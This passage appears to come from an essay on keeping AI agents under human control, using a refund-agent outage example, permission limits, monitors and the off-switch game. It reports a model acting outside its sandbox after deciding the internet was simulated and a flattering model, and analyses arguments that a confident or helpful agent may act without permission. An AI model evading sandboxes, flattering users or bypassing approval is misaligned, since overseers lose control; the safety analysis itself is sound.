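Limits on access can also change during a task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Progent, a system that can reduce an agent's permissions automatically but needs approval to expand them. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that, once an agent has read data, requires approval for any tool that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. In recordings of 1,209 ordinary runs, the rule would have required 1,904 approvals, or about 1.6 per run. That total is only nine more than under a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. The recordings cannot show how people would have answered the requests.

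To set limits in advance, people have to predict what the task will need. If it needs the internet, they may still be able to limit what the agent does there, because an agent that has to look things up online may not need to publish anything.

### A refund agent without its approval service

An online shop lets an AI agent handle refund requests. Before each payment, a separate approval service checks the request against the shop's records. If that service goes offline, the agent could carry on without approval, freeze, undo its recent refunds or hand the requests over to staff.

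All figures here are invented. The agent receives two requests a minute, each for $40, and the service normally rejects 5% of them. Every waiting customer costs the shop five cents a minute in lost goodwill. Two employees together can check one request a minute, for $1 a minute.

If the agent carries on, it pays an average of $4 a minute in bad refunds (2 × 5% × $40). If it freezes, it pays no bad refunds, but after *t* minutes 2*t* customers are waiting. If it hands over to staff, only *t* customers are waiting, because staff handle half of the requests.

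| Response | Harm per minute after *t* minutes | Total after 20 minutes | Total after 60 minutes | Total after 180 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on, with 5% bad requests | $4 | $80 | $240 | $720 |
| Carry on, with 50% bad requests | $40 | $800 | $2,400 | $7,200 |
| Freeze | $0.10*t* | $20 | $180 | $1,620 |
| Hand over | $1 + $0.05*t* | $30 | $150 | $990 |

Freezing is cheapest if the outage lasts less than 40 minutes, and handing over is cheapest between 40 minutes and two hours. After that, carrying on is cheapest, provided that only 5% of requests are bad. (The totals leave out the cost of clearing the queue afterwards.)

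But the agent cannot know what share of requests are bad, because the service that identified them is offline. Fraudsters may also notice that every request now succeeds. If there is a one in ten chance that half the requests are bad, the expected cost of carrying on rises to $7.60 a minute, and handing over remains cheaper for almost four and a half hours.

Undoing addresses only the refunds the agent has already paid. Suppose it noticed the outage after ten minutes and had paid 20 refunds by then. Taking back a legitimate refund costs the shop $10 in goodwill. If a share *p* of the refunds was bad, reversing them all is worthwhile when:

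40*p* > 10(1 − *p*)

That is true only if more than 20% were bad. At the normal 5%, the shop would recover $40 from one bad refund and lose $190 in goodwill over the other 19.

This calculation assumes the shop can get all the money back, but a fraudster may already have emptied the account. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that an action meant to offset an earlier one can fail. It also warns about retries. If the connection breaks just after the agent orders a payment, the agent may not know whether the payment went through. Trying again is safe only if there is evidence that the first payment didn't go through, or if the payment system ignores duplicates.

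The shop can combine responses. The agent could freeze as soon as the service stops responding, and call in staff if the outage seems likely to last at least another 40 minutes, long enough for their work to cover its cost. The shop could also let the agent pay up to $400 in total without approval. That would cover the first five minutes of requests and limit refund losses to $400 even if every request was bad.

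Staff may also be busy with questions from other agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents that share limited human attention. An agent can ask a question, keep looking for the answer while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. Once the agent has finished its other work, whether it should search again or ask depends on how many searches have failed. The refund agent could retry the approval service a few times before asking for help, and keep retrying while it waited.

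### Objections to the comparison

#### A wrong objective gives no signal

The refund agent had a clear sign of trouble when the approval service stopped responding, but an agent with a wrong objective may get no such sign, as happened with OpenAI's flattering model.

Monitors solve only part of this problem. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of an agent's actions, such as checking an order before paying a refund. On several benchmarks, Agent-C followed the rules in 100% of cases, with no harmful outcomes. But someone has to write the right rules first. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* recommends monitoring agents while they run because most agents plan as they go. It also warns that checking against a wrong specification gives false assurance.

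The objection is correct about fallbacks that wait for a signal, but it applies less to limits. A spending cap, like a correctly placed geofence, works whatever the agent is trying to do. People can also decide in advance which indirect signs should make an agent hand back control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) suggests uncertainty, unfamiliar conditions, high stakes and gradual drift. All of these might still have missed the flattery, which crossed no obvious boundary.

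#### Many tasks have no safe home state

A drone can usually land where it took off, but an AI agent can't undo an email that someone has already read. In the draft list by Waghmare and Sufi, 203 of the 536 tools did more than read information. Of these, 115 were in the least reversible class, and only 31 allowed exact restoration. These ratings may understate how hard the actions are to reverse. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI help, he agreed with 75 and rated another 67 as harder to reverse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering between tasks, found that few systems could reverse outside effects such as payments and deletions.

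Like AI agents, drones do not always have a safe home to return to, so the PX4 autopilot has several weaker fallbacks. Developers can create a safe state for an agent to return to. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that saves an agent's context together with the state of its environment, so the agent can return to an earlier point and try again using what it learned from the failed attempt.

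This works for files and programs, but not for messages that people have already read. The agent should leave such steps until last, and it has to get approval before taking them. For example, an agent could write 500 emails and wait for approval before sending any of them.

#### Stopping can do harm

Stopping is not always the safest response. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance, the pilot at the Orlando drone show thought it safer to finish the show than to pause it, and an AI agent stopped partway through a database change can leave it half finished.

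These are good reasons not to use the same response at every stage of a task. Developers can also divide the work to create more safe places to stop. *POLAR* describes a system called STRATUS that works in small transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. If a transaction makes things worse, a separate "undo agent" reverses it. If a task can't be divided, developers have to compare the risk of stopping with the risk of continuing at each stage, as the operator of a drone swarm does.

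#### Many copies can fail together

One wrong setting in Orlando affected hundreds of drones. Copies of an AI model can also share an error, because they have the same training and often the same instructions. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 made the same wrong assumption about a real company in four separate runs.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each fails on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, about ten agents fail each day, and a small team can deal with them. If the failures all have the same cause, no agents fail on 99 days out of 100 and all 1,000 fail on the other. The average number of failures is the same, but the team could not take over from all of them at once.

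Companies that run many copies of an AI system need at least one fallback that does not require a person. They can also start one copy before the rest, as the Melbourne operator now does with a test drone, and raise an alarm when many copies stop for the same reason. A monitor built on the same model as the copies may share their fault, so it should not be the only check.

#### A capable agent can reason about its fence

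Unlike a drone with a geofence, an AI agent can reason about whether a restriction applies. Claude Mythos 5 concluded that the real internet was a simulation and acted on that conclusion. This is a good reason to use barriers that work whatever the agent believes. But barriers can't cover everything when an agent has to act in the outside world, so it also matters whether the agent has a reason to accept being stopped.

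### When a system has reason to accept being stopped

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this question with a simple model of a human and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

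Let *U* be the value of the action to the human, which is negative if the action is harmful. Switching off has a value of zero. A perfectly rational human allows the action only if *U* is positive, so waiting is never worse for the robot than its best alternative:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Here E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. If the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, waiting is strictly better.

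Suppose a refund has an 80% chance of keeping a customer, which is worth $10 to the shop, and a 20% chance of costing the shop $30. Paying at once is worth $2 on average. Waiting for a supervisor who always decides correctly is worth $8 on average, because the supervisor blocks the bad refunds.

Real supervisors make mistakes. If the supervisor decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 8 − 14*e* dollars, which is better than paying at once if *e* is below about 43%. But if the agent is 99% sure that the refund is good, it should wait only if the supervisor is wrong less than about 3% of the time. A confident agent therefore has little reason to defer to a fallible person. Sometimes it is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also found that developers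 can't just make the agent as uncertain as possible, because that makes it less useful.

The result also assumes that the robot makes only one decision, that waiting has no downside, and that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. In the refund example, waiting did have a downside, so carrying on eventually became better than freezing. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of human error, and argues that the original assumptions about such errors and about the robot's beliefs are usually unrealistic.

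The robot must also care about what is good for the human, and developers can't assume a real model does. In Anthropic's replays, signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more doubtful but no less likely to act outside its sandbox. The comparison with the game is loose because the model had nobody to ask, but an agent that gave enough weight to the possible harm would have stopped more often.

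The main criticism of the game is that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed this assumption. In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

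| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person's best choice is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average value of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. So even a helpful assistant working with a perfectly rational person should sometimes act without permission.

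Better communication can remove this reason. If the assistant could tell the person which type of code it had, the person could make every decision correctly, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can make all the decisions without loss. But they also find that limited communication can make the assistant defer less often than it would with no communication.

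An agent that asks for approval should therefore send the reviewer the information it has along with its question. The refund agent could send the order record, the customer's message and its reason for doubt, which a reviewer could read in a minute or two. But no reviewer could read everything the agent had processed during a 34-hour run.
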